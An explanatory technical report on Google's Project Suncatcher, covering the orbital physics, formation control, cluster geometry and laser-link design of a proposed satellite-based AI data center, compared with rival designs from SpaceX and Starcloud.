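# Project Suncatcher: Google's plan for a data center divided among laser-linked satellites

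## What Google plans and why the data center is divided among satellites

Project Suncatcher is Google's research program to develop data centers in orbit. Google wants to use many solar-powered satellites rather than one large station. The satellites would carry AI chips, fly a few hundred meters apart and exchange data by laser, so that the group, or cluster, works as one computer. A first test satellite, about the size of a refrigerator and carrying four chips, went into orbit on October 1, 2026. Travis Beals, who leads the project, announced the satellite's first AI response at the end of that month in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). The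 clusters would come later, with dozens of chips on each satellite.

Google made the project public on November 4, 2025, with an overview for general readers, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025), and a longer technical paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). In the technical paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues imagine a future in which most AI computation happens in space, then work backward to a nearer goal, a system in orbit that performs roughly as well as a data center on the ground.

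Google's researchers then looked for anything that might rule the idea out. They sent 800 gigabits per second each way by laser across a short gap on a laboratory bench. They also calculated the orbits of 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of one kilometer, put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam to imitate years of radiation, and projected the price of rocket launches into the mid-2030s. Beals makes a fairly modest claim in the announcement, concluding that the core concepts are "not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers." The paper contains no finished satellite design and leaves cooling, fast links to the ground and the problem of broken chips largely to later work.

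Google's announcement planned for two prototype satellites to launch by early 2027. Google has since added an earlier launch, and that satellite is now in orbit. *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that this launch accelerated Google's timeline, and that Google placed its chips inside a ready-made satellite from Planet, its Earth-imaging partner in the project. Google does not present the full system as close. Beals told NPR that computing in orbit will probably take more than five years to become cheaper than computing on Earth.

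### Why the chips have to talk to each other

The chips are tensor processing units, or TPUs, which Google designs for training and running AI models. A TPU is built to multiply large tables of numbers very quickly, and these tables make up most of an AI model. An AI data center is a building that houses thousands of TPUs, or comparable chips from Nvidia, with their power supply and cooling. A network joins the chips and makes the data center hard to divide.

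The largest models do not fit into the memory of a single chip, so engineers cut their tables of numbers into slices and give each chip one slice. To produce a token (a word or a piece of a word), every chip multiplies its own slice. The chips must then add up their partial results before any of them can begin the next layer. This repeats for every layer and every token.

Training, the stage in which a model learns from examples, creates a second kind of traffic. Many copies of the model process different examples at the same time. After each step, the copies combine their corrections so they all begin the next step with the same numbers. The chips sit idle if the corrections arrive late.

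If a model has 100 billion adjustable numbers and each correction takes up two bytes, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the laser links that satellite builders can buy today carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. At 100 gigabits per second, sending the set from one satellite to another takes 16 seconds. At 10 terabits per second, the capacity they want for each link, it takes 0.16 seconds. Engineers can compress this traffic or send it while other work is running, but these methods help fast links as well as slow ones.

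Inside Google's data centers, a dedicated network connects each TPU to other TPUs at hundreds of gigabits per second. One ordinary satellite laser would have trouble carrying one TPU's traffic, let alone the traffic of dozens.

Inference, running a finished model to answer users, is easier to split up because users' questions are independent of one another. If the model fits on one satellite, that satellite can answer a question alone. Much of the disagreement between Google and its rivals is about how much of future demand will be for inference that a single satellite can handle.

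### Why this orbit

Google's interest in space starts with sunlight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace the idea of collecting solar power there to a 1941 short story by Isaac Asimov, and they credit a 1968 article with the first design that might have worked. Such proposals have always had trouble getting the power down to Earth. Google would avoid this problem by using the power in orbit and sending down only the results of the computation.

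Space attracts designers because a solar panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much energy in a year as a panel at mid-latitude on the ground. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1.361 kilowatts to every square meter that faces it, so a panel that faces the Sun without interruption receives about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square meter in a year. An eighth of that is about 1,490 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 170 watts per square meter around the clock. That is a reasonable value for an ordinary mid-latitude site, where night, cloud, the atmosphere and the low winter Sun all reduce the energy a panel receives.

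The factor is an upper limit. Orbit has a smaller advantage over a desert site whose panels turn to follow the Sun, because such a site produces a good deal more energy than an ordinary one. The factor also measures only energy. Whether the extra energy justifies the cost of launch is a separate calculation that depends mostly on the launch price.

In most orbits, a satellite would lose part of the advantage by passing through the Earth's shadow. Google's reference cluster is at 650 kilometers, in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. A satellite at that altitude circles the planet in a little over an hour and a half, and on a typical path it would spend roughly a third of each orbit in shadow. A higher orbit shortens the time in shadow but puts the satellite farther from its users. In *Space AI Infrastructure*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate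 that a signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel to a satellite at 600 kilometers and back, compared with about 240 milliseconds for a satellite in geostationary orbit, at 35,786 kilometers.

Low orbits of one kind, called sun-synchronous, avoid this trade-off. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly turns the plane of a satellite's orbit. With the right combination of altitude and tilt, the plane turns 360 degrees in a year, or just under one degree a day. The direction from the Earth to the Sun changes at the same average rate, so the orbit keeps its angle to the Sun through the seasons.

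In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night, where people on the ground see a sunrise or a sunset. The Sun stays off to one side of the satellite throughout each orbit, and the satellite hardly ever enters shadow. Singh (2026), in *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?*, estimates that solar panels there produce 90 to 95 percent of what they would in a year of unbroken full sunlight. Because the satellite spends so little time in darkness, it needs only small batteries, which saves weight.

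The orbit passes over any given city only around dawn and dusk, so at other hours data has to take a longer route. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept longer delays to some places on the ground in exchange for the power. The orbit is also a narrow band of space that other companies want for the same reason.

### One structure, separate satellites or a tight cluster

A large data center weighs far more than one rocket can lift, so anyone who wants one in orbit has to launch it in parts. Designs differ in what happens to the parts once they reach orbit.

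The most literal approach is to join the parts of the data center into one structure. In September 2024 the American startup Starcloud, then called Lumen Orbit, published *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), a white paper on a very large orbital data center. The paper argues that Western utilities, slowed by planning rules, cannot build power plants as fast as AI requires. *Data Centers in Space*, by the newsletter writer jmcglock, summarizes the design as a 5-gigawatt data center with a solar array about 4 kilometers long and 4 kilometers wide, made of very thin silicon cells that turn 22 percent of the sunlight into electricity. With sunlight at 1.361 kilowatts per square meter, such an array would produce about 4.8 gigawatts, close to the stated 5.

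A single structure would keep the chips close together, so they could exchange data through cables and glass fiber, as they do on the ground, without aiming lasers at moving targets or flying in formation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but list three drawbacks. The spacecraft would be much larger than any existing or planned rocket, so people or robots would have to assemble it in space. It would be cumbersome to steer out of the way of debris. It would also need extra mass to hold itself together over kilometers. Wang and colleagues add that when debris or a solar storm disables one satellite in a group, the others can take over its work and the operator replaces only the damaged one, which is harder to do with part of a single platform.

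These objections are plausible, but Google's paper does not estimate how much a 4-kilometer frame would weigh or what its assembly would cost. Nor does it compare the frame with the lasers, thrusters and control systems that each separate satellite must carry. Google's preference for separate satellites is an engineering judgment, and the history of construction in orbit gives it some support. Starcloud may now hold a similar view. *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026) reports that the company has since applied to US regulators for a constellation of 88,000 satellites with a total computing capacity of 20 gigawatts, about 227 kilowatts each. The application shows that the large structure is no longer Starcloud's whole plan, though the company may not have given it up.

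SpaceX goes furthest in the other direction, with a proposal for up to one million satellites. On January 30, 2026, it applied for permission to operate what it calls an orbital data center system, and the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), put the request out for comment. The satellites would orbit at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, some of them in sun-synchronous orbits, with laser links between them. One million is more than a hundred times the roughly 9,400 working satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space*.

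SpaceX's page about a planned model named AI1 explains more clearly what such a satellite would do. AI1 would have a wingspan of 70 meters and supply its chips with an average of 120 kilowatts. The page describes its computing as "localized", meaning that each satellite does a whole job itself and sends the answer to Earth through the Starlink network. This avoids the two hardest parts of Google's plan, because the satellites do not need to fly in formation and the links between them carry questions and answers instead of the constant internal traffic of a divided model.

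But every job then has to fit on one satellite. Wang and colleagues compare 120 kilowatts to the power demand of a single rack of Nvidia chips. That is enough for many models, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips at once.

The same authors calculate the delay when an operator splits a model over widely spaced satellites. In their example, satellites share an orbit at 800 kilometers with gaps of about 4,900 kilometers. Each token has to cross at least one gap, which takes light 16.4 milliseconds. This limits a single user's answer to about 60 tokens per second, even if the chips themselves took no time at all. If the satellites are at most 2 kilometers apart, as in a cluster like Google's, the delay falls to 6.7 millionths of a second, similar to delays inside a data center on the ground.

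That example somewhat overstates the advantage of a tight cluster. Gaps of 4,900 kilometers imply only about nine satellites around the whole orbit, and a constellation of a million would have far smaller gaps. Even then, satellites that fly independently do not keep a fixed arrangement, and those on different orbital planes keep drifting past one another, so a large model spread across them would need the links between satellites to change constantly.

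Google's design falls between the other two. It spreads a single data center over many separate satellites, an approach known as "fractionalized", though Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call it "modular". Each satellite is small enough to launch in one piece, so nobody has to build anything in orbit. An operator can start with a few satellites, add more, and retire old ones as better chips appear. Because the satellites stay within about a kilometer of a common center, lasers can replace the cables.

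The satellites would fly close together so that their lasers can deliver enough light. A laser beam widens as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away catches a quarter of the light, and the equipment that carries data-center traffic needs thousands of times more light than a conventional long-range satellite link delivers. Google chose to shorten the distance rather than look for much stronger lasers or much larger telescopes.

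Dividing the data center among satellites replaces difficulties of construction with difficulties of flying in formation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that their formation would be significantly larger and much tighter than any that has flown. The satellites have to hold their positions for years without colliding, while each keeps several laser beams pointed at its neighbors. Each also needs its own thrusters, navigation equipment and control computer, which the parts of a single structure could share.

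Whether dividing a data center among satellites is worth the trouble depends on what work customers want done. If most of it is inference with models that fit in one rack, SpaceX's approach gives the same result with much less risk. But Wang and colleagues argue that the largest models, and AI agents that call on many other models and tools, will usually need more memory and computing power than one satellite has. They propose combining the two approaches, with tight clusters in dawn-dusk orbit doing the heavy computing and a widely spread constellation handling small jobs and carrying data to and from users.

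Singh is more doubtful about training, the task that would benefit most from a tight cluster. Singh rates language model training as unsuitable for orbit until satellites have laser links, and suitable only in special cases after that, because the training data is on the ground and would have to be sent up. These ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the objection about data is valid, and faster lasers between satellites would not help with that transfer.

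Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention methods that train a model with much less communication between groups of chips, and they welcome these methods as a protection against network faults. If the methods became good enough for the largest models, they too would weaken the case for flying satellites so close together, a possibility the paper does not discuss. For now, the tight cluster supports the most kinds of work, including the kinds that Google's existing software and chips are designed for.

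### How many satellites it would take

Google has not decided how large a satellite should be or how many TPUs it should carry. The technical paper leaves both to "economic and engineering considerations" and offers the 81-satellite cluster as an illustration that may change. NPR later reported "dozens" of TPUs per satellite. Maxwell, citing the New York Times, mentions long-term designs with more than 80 satellites and a custom satellite, still under consideration, about as long as a soccer field. None of these details determines a satellite's power, so any estimate of the system's size has to use a figure from elsewhere.

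The closest available figure is in the technical paper. To compare launch costs, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated the solar power of the Starlink v2 mini, one of SpaceX's internet satellites, at 28 kilowatts. They assumed that solar cells cover 90 percent of its roughly 105 square meters of panels and convert 22 percent of the light. If each of the 81 satellites had that much power, the cluster would have 2.3 megawatts, about as much as a small data center on the ground.

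The table shows how the result changes from one satellite to another. The 100-kilowatt row uses a round number for a large future satellite, and the plans of SpaceX and Starcloud suggest that this much power is not excessive.

| Power per satellite | Where the figure comes from | Cluster of 81 | Satellites for 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 kW | Starlink v2 mini, as estimated by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 2.3 MW | about 35,700 |
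| 100 kW | round number for illustration | 8.1 MW | 10,000 |
| 120 kW | average for the chips of AI1, from SpaceX | 9.7 MW | about 8,300 |
| 227 kW | Starcloud's application, from Rising | 18.4 MW | about 4,400 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first counts all the electricity from the panels, including some that goes to lasers, thrusters and control systems, while the AI1 figure is for the chips alone. The rows differ so much that this hardly matters.

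Beals expects a "more radical satellite design", with solar panels, chips and cooling built as one unit, to become useful at the scale of a gigawatt. Reaching a gigawatt with 100-kilowatt satellites would take 10,000 of them, or about 123 clusters of 81. Google could also make the clusters bigger. At a fixed minimum spacing, the number of satellites grows with the square of the cluster's radius, so all 10,000 would fit into one cluster with a radius of about 11 kilometers. But data would then have to hop across many more satellites to cross the cluster, and the forces that pull a formation apart grow with its size.

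Keeping satellites apart takes a lot of room. Starcloud's array would produce about 300 megawatts per square kilometer. Google's 81 satellites, at 28 kilowatts each, would fly inside an ellipse 2 kilometers long and 1 kilometer wide. They would produce about 1.4 megawatts per square kilometer, roughly 1/200 as much. Larger satellites would narrow the difference, but most of the space in a cluster has to stay empty so that the satellites do not collide. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues nevertheless write about terawatts of computing in the dawn-dusk band. At 100 kilowatts per satellite, one terawatt would take ten million satellites, ten times as many as SpaceX has asked to fly.

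## How the satellites of a cluster stay together

Two satellites in the same circular orbit, one 100 meters behind the other, keep roughly that distance without using their engines. A cluster needs a more compact arrangement, because 81 satellites in single file at that spacing would form a line 8 kilometers long. Google wants some of them to fly above or below others. But a satellite in a higher circular orbit takes longer to go around the Earth, so it would fall behind and leave the group. Google's design avoids this with orbits that differ slightly in shape but take the same time to complete.

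### Why the satellites circle a common center

The time a satellite takes to go around the Earth depends only on the length of its orbit's longest axis, so a circular orbit and a slightly oval one can take the same time. If one satellite follows the circle and a second follows the oval, the second is lower than the first for half of each orbit and pulls ahead. For the other half it is higher and drops back by the same amount. Seen from the first satellite, the second travels around it in a closed loop once per orbit. This loop results entirely from the difference between their paths around the Earth, since their gravitational pull on each other is far too weak to matter.

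Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started from the Hill-Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a standard description of how one satellite moves relative to another. The equations use coordinates that travel with the center of the cluster. The height above the center is x, the distance ahead of it in the direction of flight is y, and the distance to the side, out of the plane of the orbit, is z. One prime mark stands for speed and two for acceleration, and n is the rate at which the center moves around the Earth, in radians per second. Without thrust, the equations are:

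x″ − 2n y′ − 3n² x = 0

y″ + 2n x′ = 0

z″ + n² z = 0

They treat the Earth as a point and the central orbit as a perfect circle, and they hold only for distances that are tiny compared with the orbit. According to the second equation, the sum y′ + 2nx never changes. The satellite comes back to the same place after every orbit only if this sum is zero, which gives the no-drift condition:

y′ = −2n x

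A satellite that meets this condition moves as follows:

x = A cos(nt + φ)

y = −2A sin(nt + φ)

Here A is the satellite's greatest height above the center, t is the time, and φ sets the starting point. The factor of 2 makes the path an ellipse twice as long as it is high. The third equation describes a separate side-to-side swing, which also takes one orbit. A designer can make this swing as large as needed or leave it out.

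The satellites move slowly relative to the center of the cluster. *Decentralized Formation Control with Differential Drag for Close-Proximity Satellite Clusters* (McKeen and Manchester, 2026), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), simulates the control of a cluster like Google's. It uses an orbital period of 97.73 minutes at 650 kilometers, which makes n about 0.00107. A satellite whose ellipse reaches 1 kilometer ahead of and behind the center moves at about 0.5 meters per second at those far ends, and at about 1.1 meters per second, a slow walk, when it is 500 meters above or below the center. The whole cluster travels around the Earth at about 7.5 kilometers per second.

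A small error in the size of its orbit makes a satellite drift out of position. For every meter that the orbit is too large, the satellite falls behind at an average speed of 1.5n meters per second. One orbit lasts 2π/n seconds, so the satellite loses 3π meters, or about 9.4 meters, each time it goes around. It completes almost 15 orbits a day and so drifts about 140 meters a day, which is more than the closest spacing in Google's cluster. McKeen and Manchester calculate that an error of 1 centimeter per second in forward speed changes the size of the orbit by 19 meters, which would make the satellite drift about 175 meters in a single orbit.

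### Google's cluster of 81 satellites

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged all 81 satellites in the plane of the orbit. They used a square grid, mostly because it is easy to describe. Each satellite follows its own ellipse around the cluster's center, and every ellipse has the same 2:1 shape. The largest ellipses extend 1 kilometer ahead of and behind the center, and 500 meters above and below it.

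The satellites keep their grid arrangement throughout this motion, as a map can help to show. Each satellite is a dot on the map. The dot's distance from the middle is the greatest height the satellite reaches above the cluster's center, and its direction from the middle shows where on the ellipse the satellite starts. McKeen and Manchester place the dots on a square grid, spaced 100 meters apart, and exactly 81 fit within 500 meters of the middle. Rotating the map once per orbit and stretching it to twice its length in the direction of flight gives the satellites' real positions.

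Two satellites that are neighbors on the map are then 100 meters apart when one is above the other and 200 meters apart when one is ahead of the other. Each pair goes through both arrangements twice per orbit. In the simulation by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the cluster's shape likewise goes through two full cycles per orbit, and the distance between neighbors varies between about 100 and 200 meters.

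This motion also makes it easier to keep the lasers aimed. The satellites keep their solar panels toward the Sun, so they hardly turn relative to the stars, and a neighbor also stays in roughly the same direction relative to the stars. According to the equations above, the line to it swings by about 19 degrees to either side while its length doubles and shrinks again. A laser has to follow that swing, but it never has to switch to another satellite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a stable set of neighbors one of the requirements for the layout.

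### What the Earth's bulge does to the pattern

The equations leave out the effect of the Earth's bulge on orbits, which engineers call the J2 effect. This effect turns the orbital plane once a year, and it also distorts the cluster because it is slightly different for satellites in different orbits.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues correct for this by making the ellipses slightly taller, with a new ratio of 2:1.0037. This adds less than 2 meters to the 500-meter height of the largest ellipse. They calculate that countering the remaining drift would take less than 3 meters per second of delta-v a year for each kilometer a satellite is from the central orbit. (Delta-v is the total change of speed that a satellite's thrusters must supply, and it determines how much propellant the satellite needs.) They call the calculation simplistic, but they expect the whole formation to need only modest delta-v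 beyond what a single satellite needs to hold a precise orbit.

The simulation behind Google's published figures includes Earth's gravity and equatorial bulge but leaves out air drag, pressure from sunlight, thrusters and errors in measuring position. The software company a.i. solutions later reproduced the cluster in its own orbit simulator and saw the same two cycles per orbit. When its engineers added the bulge and air drag, the cluster's shape drifted as expected, but they did not publish how far.

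The serious weakness of a flat sheet is that neighbors regularly pass through the same height, one directly behind the other, so only their distance along the flight path keeps them apart. Small errors build up fastest in that direction. As a remedy, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention giving each satellite a sideways swing so that neighbors never line up. McKeen and Manchester use such a layout for most of their study. Seen from the front, their cluster is a square grid that turns as one piece, with 100 meters between the nearest satellites. A satellite that drifts forward or backward slides past its neighbors at first.

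The swing to the side makes the cluster harder to maintain because it requires orbits with slightly different tilts, which the bulge turns at different rates. *Power-Efficiency and Scalability Analysis of Magnetically-Actuated Satellite Swarms via Convex Optimization* (2026), a study of satellites that steer with magnetic forces, gives equations of motion that include the bulge's effect, known as J2. In these equations, the swing to the side and the loop in the orbital plane take slightly different times, so they get out of step unless the satellites steer.

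McKeen and Manchester find that the pattern of loops turns by about 3.2 degrees a day. If the satellites held the pattern of swings still, some neighbors would line up again after about 28 days. The thrusters can turn the swings at the same rate as the loops, but this roughly doubles the propellant needed for this task. The task then requires a velocity change of about 19 meters per second a year for an average satellite and 29 for one at the rim. The rim figure is about ten times what Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect for the flat cluster.

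Even so, the satellites need little propellant. McKeen and Manchester base their model on SpaceX's 575-kilogram Starlink v2 mini and add up all the maneuvers it would make in three years, including raising its orbit to counter air drag and a reserve for avoiding collisions. A satellite at the rim would need a total velocity change of 96 to 162 meters per second, depending on how active the Sun is. That takes 2.3 to 3.8 kilograms of propellant, less than 1 percent of the satellite's mass. An average satellite in the flat cluster would need 9 to 75 meters per second. These budgets assume thrusters that push exactly sideways, and a real installation might waste some propellant in other directions. Only a large error in the budgets would make propellant a reason not to build the cluster.

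### Steering with air and sunlight

A little air remains at 650 kilometers. In the model that McKeen and Manchester use, this air is 23 times as dense when the Sun is very active as when it is quiet. At average density, it slows a satellite whose panels directly face the oncoming air by less than a millionth of a meter per second every second. Sunlight pushes on the panels about as hard as the air does.

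Drag pulls the cluster apart when it affects some satellites more than others, for example when one satellite tilts its panels a little more than its neighbors do. If drag were equal, the whole cluster would sink together, and the thrusters could raise it again. Counterintuitively, a satellite with extra drag moves ahead of the others, because it drops into a smaller orbit that takes less time to complete. The distance it gains grows with the square of the time. In an example from McKeen and Manchester, a satellite that tilts to catch more air gains 6.7 meters in one orbit and 27 meters in two. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say differences in drag may be the most important disturbance after J2, but they did not simulate them.

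The cluster needs a way to correct these errors for years, and Google proposes a method from machine learning. A program simulates the motion of all the satellites under a controller with adjustable settings and adds up a penalty whenever satellites leave their proper places. Because every step of the simulation is a smooth calculation, the program can work backward to calculate how a small change in each setting would change the penalty. It then adjusts all the settings slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats the process. Engineers train neural networks in much the same way, so Google could use JAX, its own machine learning software.

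Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose this method in a supplement to their paper but report no test of such a controller. In Google's 2025 overview, Beals mentions a differentiable model written in JAX, the kind of simulation the method needs, but Google used it to refine the calculated orbits, not to steer satellites. The method also depends on knowing the forces well, because any force the model leaves out causes unexpected drift that the thrusters have to correct.

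McKeen and Manchester have tested a different controller, though only in simulation. They expected to rely mostly on thrusters and worried that the exhaust would hit satellites 100 meters away, but they found that the satellites could control their motion within the orbital plane by tilting their panels. Each satellite may turn up to 20 degrees away from the Sun, which changes both the drag and the push of the sunlight and reduces its solar power by at most about 6 percent. Google's partner Planet has already used differences in drag to spread its satellites along their orbits.

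Thrusters then only have to raise the orbit and maintain the swings to the side. To maintain the swings, they fire at right angles to the orbital plane, and in the grid layouts every neighbor is more than 60 degrees away from that line. A standard burn lasts 15 seconds and changes the satellite's speed by only 4.4 millimeters per second.

About every three minutes in the simulation, each satellite's controller predicts where several possible tilts would leave the satellite and chooses the best one. McKeen and Manchester simulated 81 satellites under nine combinations of Sun angle and solar activity, including the effects of J2, drag and sunlight. After 110 orbits, a little over a week, the satellites were typically about 3 meters from their assigned places. One run lasted 600 orbits, or 41 days, and the error did not grow. In a test of the simulation's accuracy, the worst satellite strayed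 by at most 6 to 8 meters, which is small compared with the minimum of 100 meters between neighbors.

When the Sun is directly above the orbital plane, panels that face it are already edge-on to the oncoming air, so tilting them can add drag but can hardly reduce it. At average solar activity, the largest possible increase in drag is about 13 times the largest decrease. The controller must therefore avoid errors that it could correct only by reducing drag.

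Getting the satellites into formation is also harder than keeping them there. The basic controller could gather a cluster with a typical scatter of 26 meters but failed at 35 meters. When each satellite first used its thrusters to correct the size of its orbit, which took an average velocity change of 8.7 centimeters per second, the controller could handle a scatter of 173 meters. Some satellites came dangerously close to others on the way, so McKeen and Manchester conclude that a real deployment would need planned paths. They have not proved that the controller is stable in all circumstances or simulated the years a mission would last.

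### Knowing where the satellites are

A controller can only correct errors that it can measure. In their simulations, McKeen and Manchester assumed that the satellites can determine their positions to about 1 meter, and the controller ignores smaller errors so that it does not react to noise. A real system would probably combine satellite navigation, a model of the orbits and measurements from the laser links, but they have not demonstrated one.

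The center of the cluster is the average of all the satellites' positions, so no satellite has to fly there. In a test of how the satellites could agree on where the center is, each one kept its own estimate and adjusted it once a second toward the estimates of up to four neighbors. The 81 estimates started with a disagreement of 1.4 kilometers and came within 1 meter of one another in under four minutes. With half of the links broken, this took about twice as long.

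This arrangement has no central satellite whose failure would leave the others without a reference, but one satellite's bad data can still affect the rest. If a satellite reports a position that is wrong by 810 meters, the calculated center moves by 10 meters for everyone. The present version cannot reject such a report. McKeen and Manchester suggest that neighbors could detect the error by checking the reported position against the direction of their laser beams.

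NASA's Starling mission, a group of small satellites, has given engineers some experience with these problems in orbit. In its StarFOX experiment, the satellites combined their sightings of objects. Simone D'Amico, who directs the Stanford Space Rendezvous Lab, told SpaceNews that sharing sightings of the same object lets the satellites determine its orbit faster and more accurately, and also improves their estimates of their own orbits.

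The Stanford Space Rendezvous Lab compared the motion of two Starling satellites with its model of the forces on them. One moved as expected, but the other had experienced a steady push that the model did not explain. The push changed its speed by a total of about 1 to 2 meters per second, which is a large part of the yearly correction that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect for a satellite at the rim of their cluster.

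Pairs of satellites have flown as close together as Google plans. Germany's two TanDEM-X radar satellites have operated a few hundred meters apart, and in 2025 the European Space Agency's two Proba-3 satellites held a distance of about 150 meters for hours at a time. But a cluster of 81 satellites has 3,240 distances between pairs to control, rather than one. The earlier research on drag control that McKeen and Manchester reviewed involved either satellites kilometers apart or at most a few dozen satellites. Google's prototype, whose launch Beals announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026), flies alone, so it does not yet provide experience with flying in formation.

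### Fitting more satellites into the same space

Google's flat grid uses its space poorly. The ellipses are only half as high as they are long, so they leave much of a circle with a 1-kilometer radius empty. The distances between neighbors also keep changing, so a grid that never brings satellites closer than 100 meters has to leave 200 meters between many of them at other times.

*Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-Based Datacenters* (Pénot and Balakrishnan, 2026), also from MIT, solves both problems by tilting the sheet. Each satellite swings to the side in step with its rise and fall. A satellite at the rim still rises 500 meters, but it also moves 866 meters to the side, which puts it 1 kilometer from the center. The ellipse becomes a circle, and the sheet lies at 60 degrees to the plane of the orbit.

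When every satellite moves in a circle at the same rate, the cluster turns like a solid wheel. The distances between satellites stay fixed, so designers can pack them in a hexagonal pattern, the densest possible on a flat surface. At the same radius and minimum spacing as Google's example, 367 satellites fit. Fixed distances would also make it easier to set up permanent laser links, and Pénot and Balakrishnan work out a network of such links.

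A flat design leaves most of the surrounding sphere empty, so they also stacked tilted sheets along the direction of flight. The number of satellites in this three-dimensional cluster grows with the cube of the radius. In one example with a radius of 1 kilometer, the cluster holds 264 satellites, fewer than the single tilted sheet. It holds more than the sheet once the radius exceeds 13.5 times the minimum spacing, or 1.35 kilometers if the satellites stay at least 100 meters apart. By their formulas, a radius of 2 kilometers would allow about 2,100 satellites in the three-dimensional cluster, about 1,450 in the tilted sheet and 320 in Google's grid.

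In denser clusters, satellites begin to block one another's sunlight. To estimate this effect, Pénot and Balakrishnan replaced each satellite with a disc that always faces the Sun. Shading begins at a disc radius of 50 meters in Google's grid, 19 meters in the tilted sheet, and 3 meters in the three-dimensional cluster. They represent a Starlink v2 mini as a disc with a radius of 15 meters, which would fit in the tilted sheet without shading but not in the three-dimensional cluster. Discs are a worst case, because real panels are often long and narrow and would block less light.

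These limits are too generous for another reason, which is that the calculation always places the Sun 8 degrees from a line at right angles to the orbital plane. That is correct at the equinoxes, but the Sun moves about 23 degrees north and south of the equator during the year, so the angle reaches about 31 degrees at one solstice and 15 at the other. McKeen and Manchester allow for the seasons in their study of the same orbit, and their Sun angles also reach 31 degrees.

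In the tilted sheet, how large the satellites can be without shading one another depends heavily on the season. The sheet keeps its 60-degree tilt throughout the orbit, so at one point in each orbit its tilt and the angle of the Sun add up. With the Sun at 8 degrees, the sum is 68 degrees, and satellites 100 meters apart appear only 37 meters apart from the Sun, which is why discs with a radius of 19 meters begin to overlap. With the Sun at 15 degrees, the largest radius that avoids overlap falls to about 13 meters, and the model of a Starlink v2 mini no longer fits. Once the angle passes 30 degrees, which would be the case for about 40 days around one solstice, the sheet turns edge-on to the Sun during every orbit, and satellites of any practical size shade one another.

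Google's flat grid is affected much less, because it lies in the plane of the orbit and never turns edge-on to the Sun. Its limit drops from 50 meters to about 43. The table compares the three designs, with the seasonal limits calculated from the same disc model.

| Cluster with 1 km radius and 100 m minimum spacing | Satellites | Turns rigidly | Shading begins, Sun at 8° | Shading begins, Sun at 31° |
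|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's flat grid | 81 | no | 50 m radius | about 43 m radius |
| Tilted sheet | 367 | yes | 19 m radius | any practical size |
| Three-dimensional cluster | 264 in one example | no | 3 m radius | not calculated |

Brief shading does not rule out the tilted sheet, because its operator could add batteries, reduce the computing load for part of each orbit in that season, or space the satellites farther apart. But Pénot and Balakrishnan chose to require full sunlight for every satellite.

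The tilted sheet would also need more propellant than Google's grid. Pénot and Balakrishnan left the Earth's bulge out of their orbit calculations. The bulge would slowly put the loops out of step with the sideways swings and spoil the circles within weeks. By McKeen and Manchester's formula, the velocity change needed to prevent this is proportional to the size of the sideways swing. The outermost satellites would need roughly 50 meters per second a year, compared with less than 3 in the flat grid. This is feasible, but a more serious drawback is that neighbors in the tilted sheet regularly fly directly behind one another, as in Google's flat grid, so the sheet gives no extra protection when a satellite drifts along the orbit.

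All three designs space satellites 100 meters apart, which may be too close for the satellites companies are now discussing. SpaceX's planned AI1, with a 70-meter wingspan, would fit in Google's grid but would cause shading in the tilted sheet in every season. Google is considering a custom satellite about as long as a soccer field, which is also about the distance between two neighbors. Doubling the spacing to 200 meters would make room for it, but a cluster with a radius of 1 kilometer would then hold only 21 satellites on Google's grid.

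## How the laser links reach data-center speeds

Google wants each link between neighboring satellites to carry 10 terabits per second, a hundred times what the best laser terminals on the market carry, though those terminals work over thousands of kilometers. In Google's 2025 overview, Beals gave a higher target of tens of terabits per second, while the latest version of the technical paper uses about 10 for a single link. The two figures are compatible because two satellites can exchange several beams at once.

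Google's researchers want to close the gap mostly with equipment that telecommunications companies already use on long fiber cables. One transceiver, a device that turns electrical signals into light and back again, can send 400 gigabits per second. Google would run 24 transceivers, each on a slightly different color of infrared light, and send all the colors down one beam, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second. Engineers call this wavelength multiplexing. To carry more data, Google would add more beams next to the first, which is called spatial multiplexing. Both methods depend on the distance between the satellites, because wavelength multiplexing requires enough light to reach the other satellite and spatial multiplexing requires the beams to stay narrow on the way.

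### From one satellite's chips to the next

A transceiver contains a small laser that produces light of a single wavelength near 1.55 micrometers. The telecommunications industry built its equipment around this wavelength because glass fiber transmits it especially well. To write data onto the light, a modulator changes the height of the waves and the timing of their peaks. It uses 16 combinations of height and timing, so each combination encodes four bits. It does the same with a second wave of the same color that vibrates at right angles to the first, so each symbol, or pair of combinations, carries eight bits. At 50 billion symbols per second, the transceiver sends 400 gigabits per second. Real transceivers send symbols somewhat faster because some of the bits are for correcting errors.

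The 24 colors are 100 gigahertz apart in frequency, so their signals do not overlap. They take up half of the C-band, the range of wavelengths that fiber networks use most, and the other half is presumably for data traveling the opposite way. With a spacing of 75 gigahertz, 32 colors would fit and a beam could carry 12.8 terabits per second.

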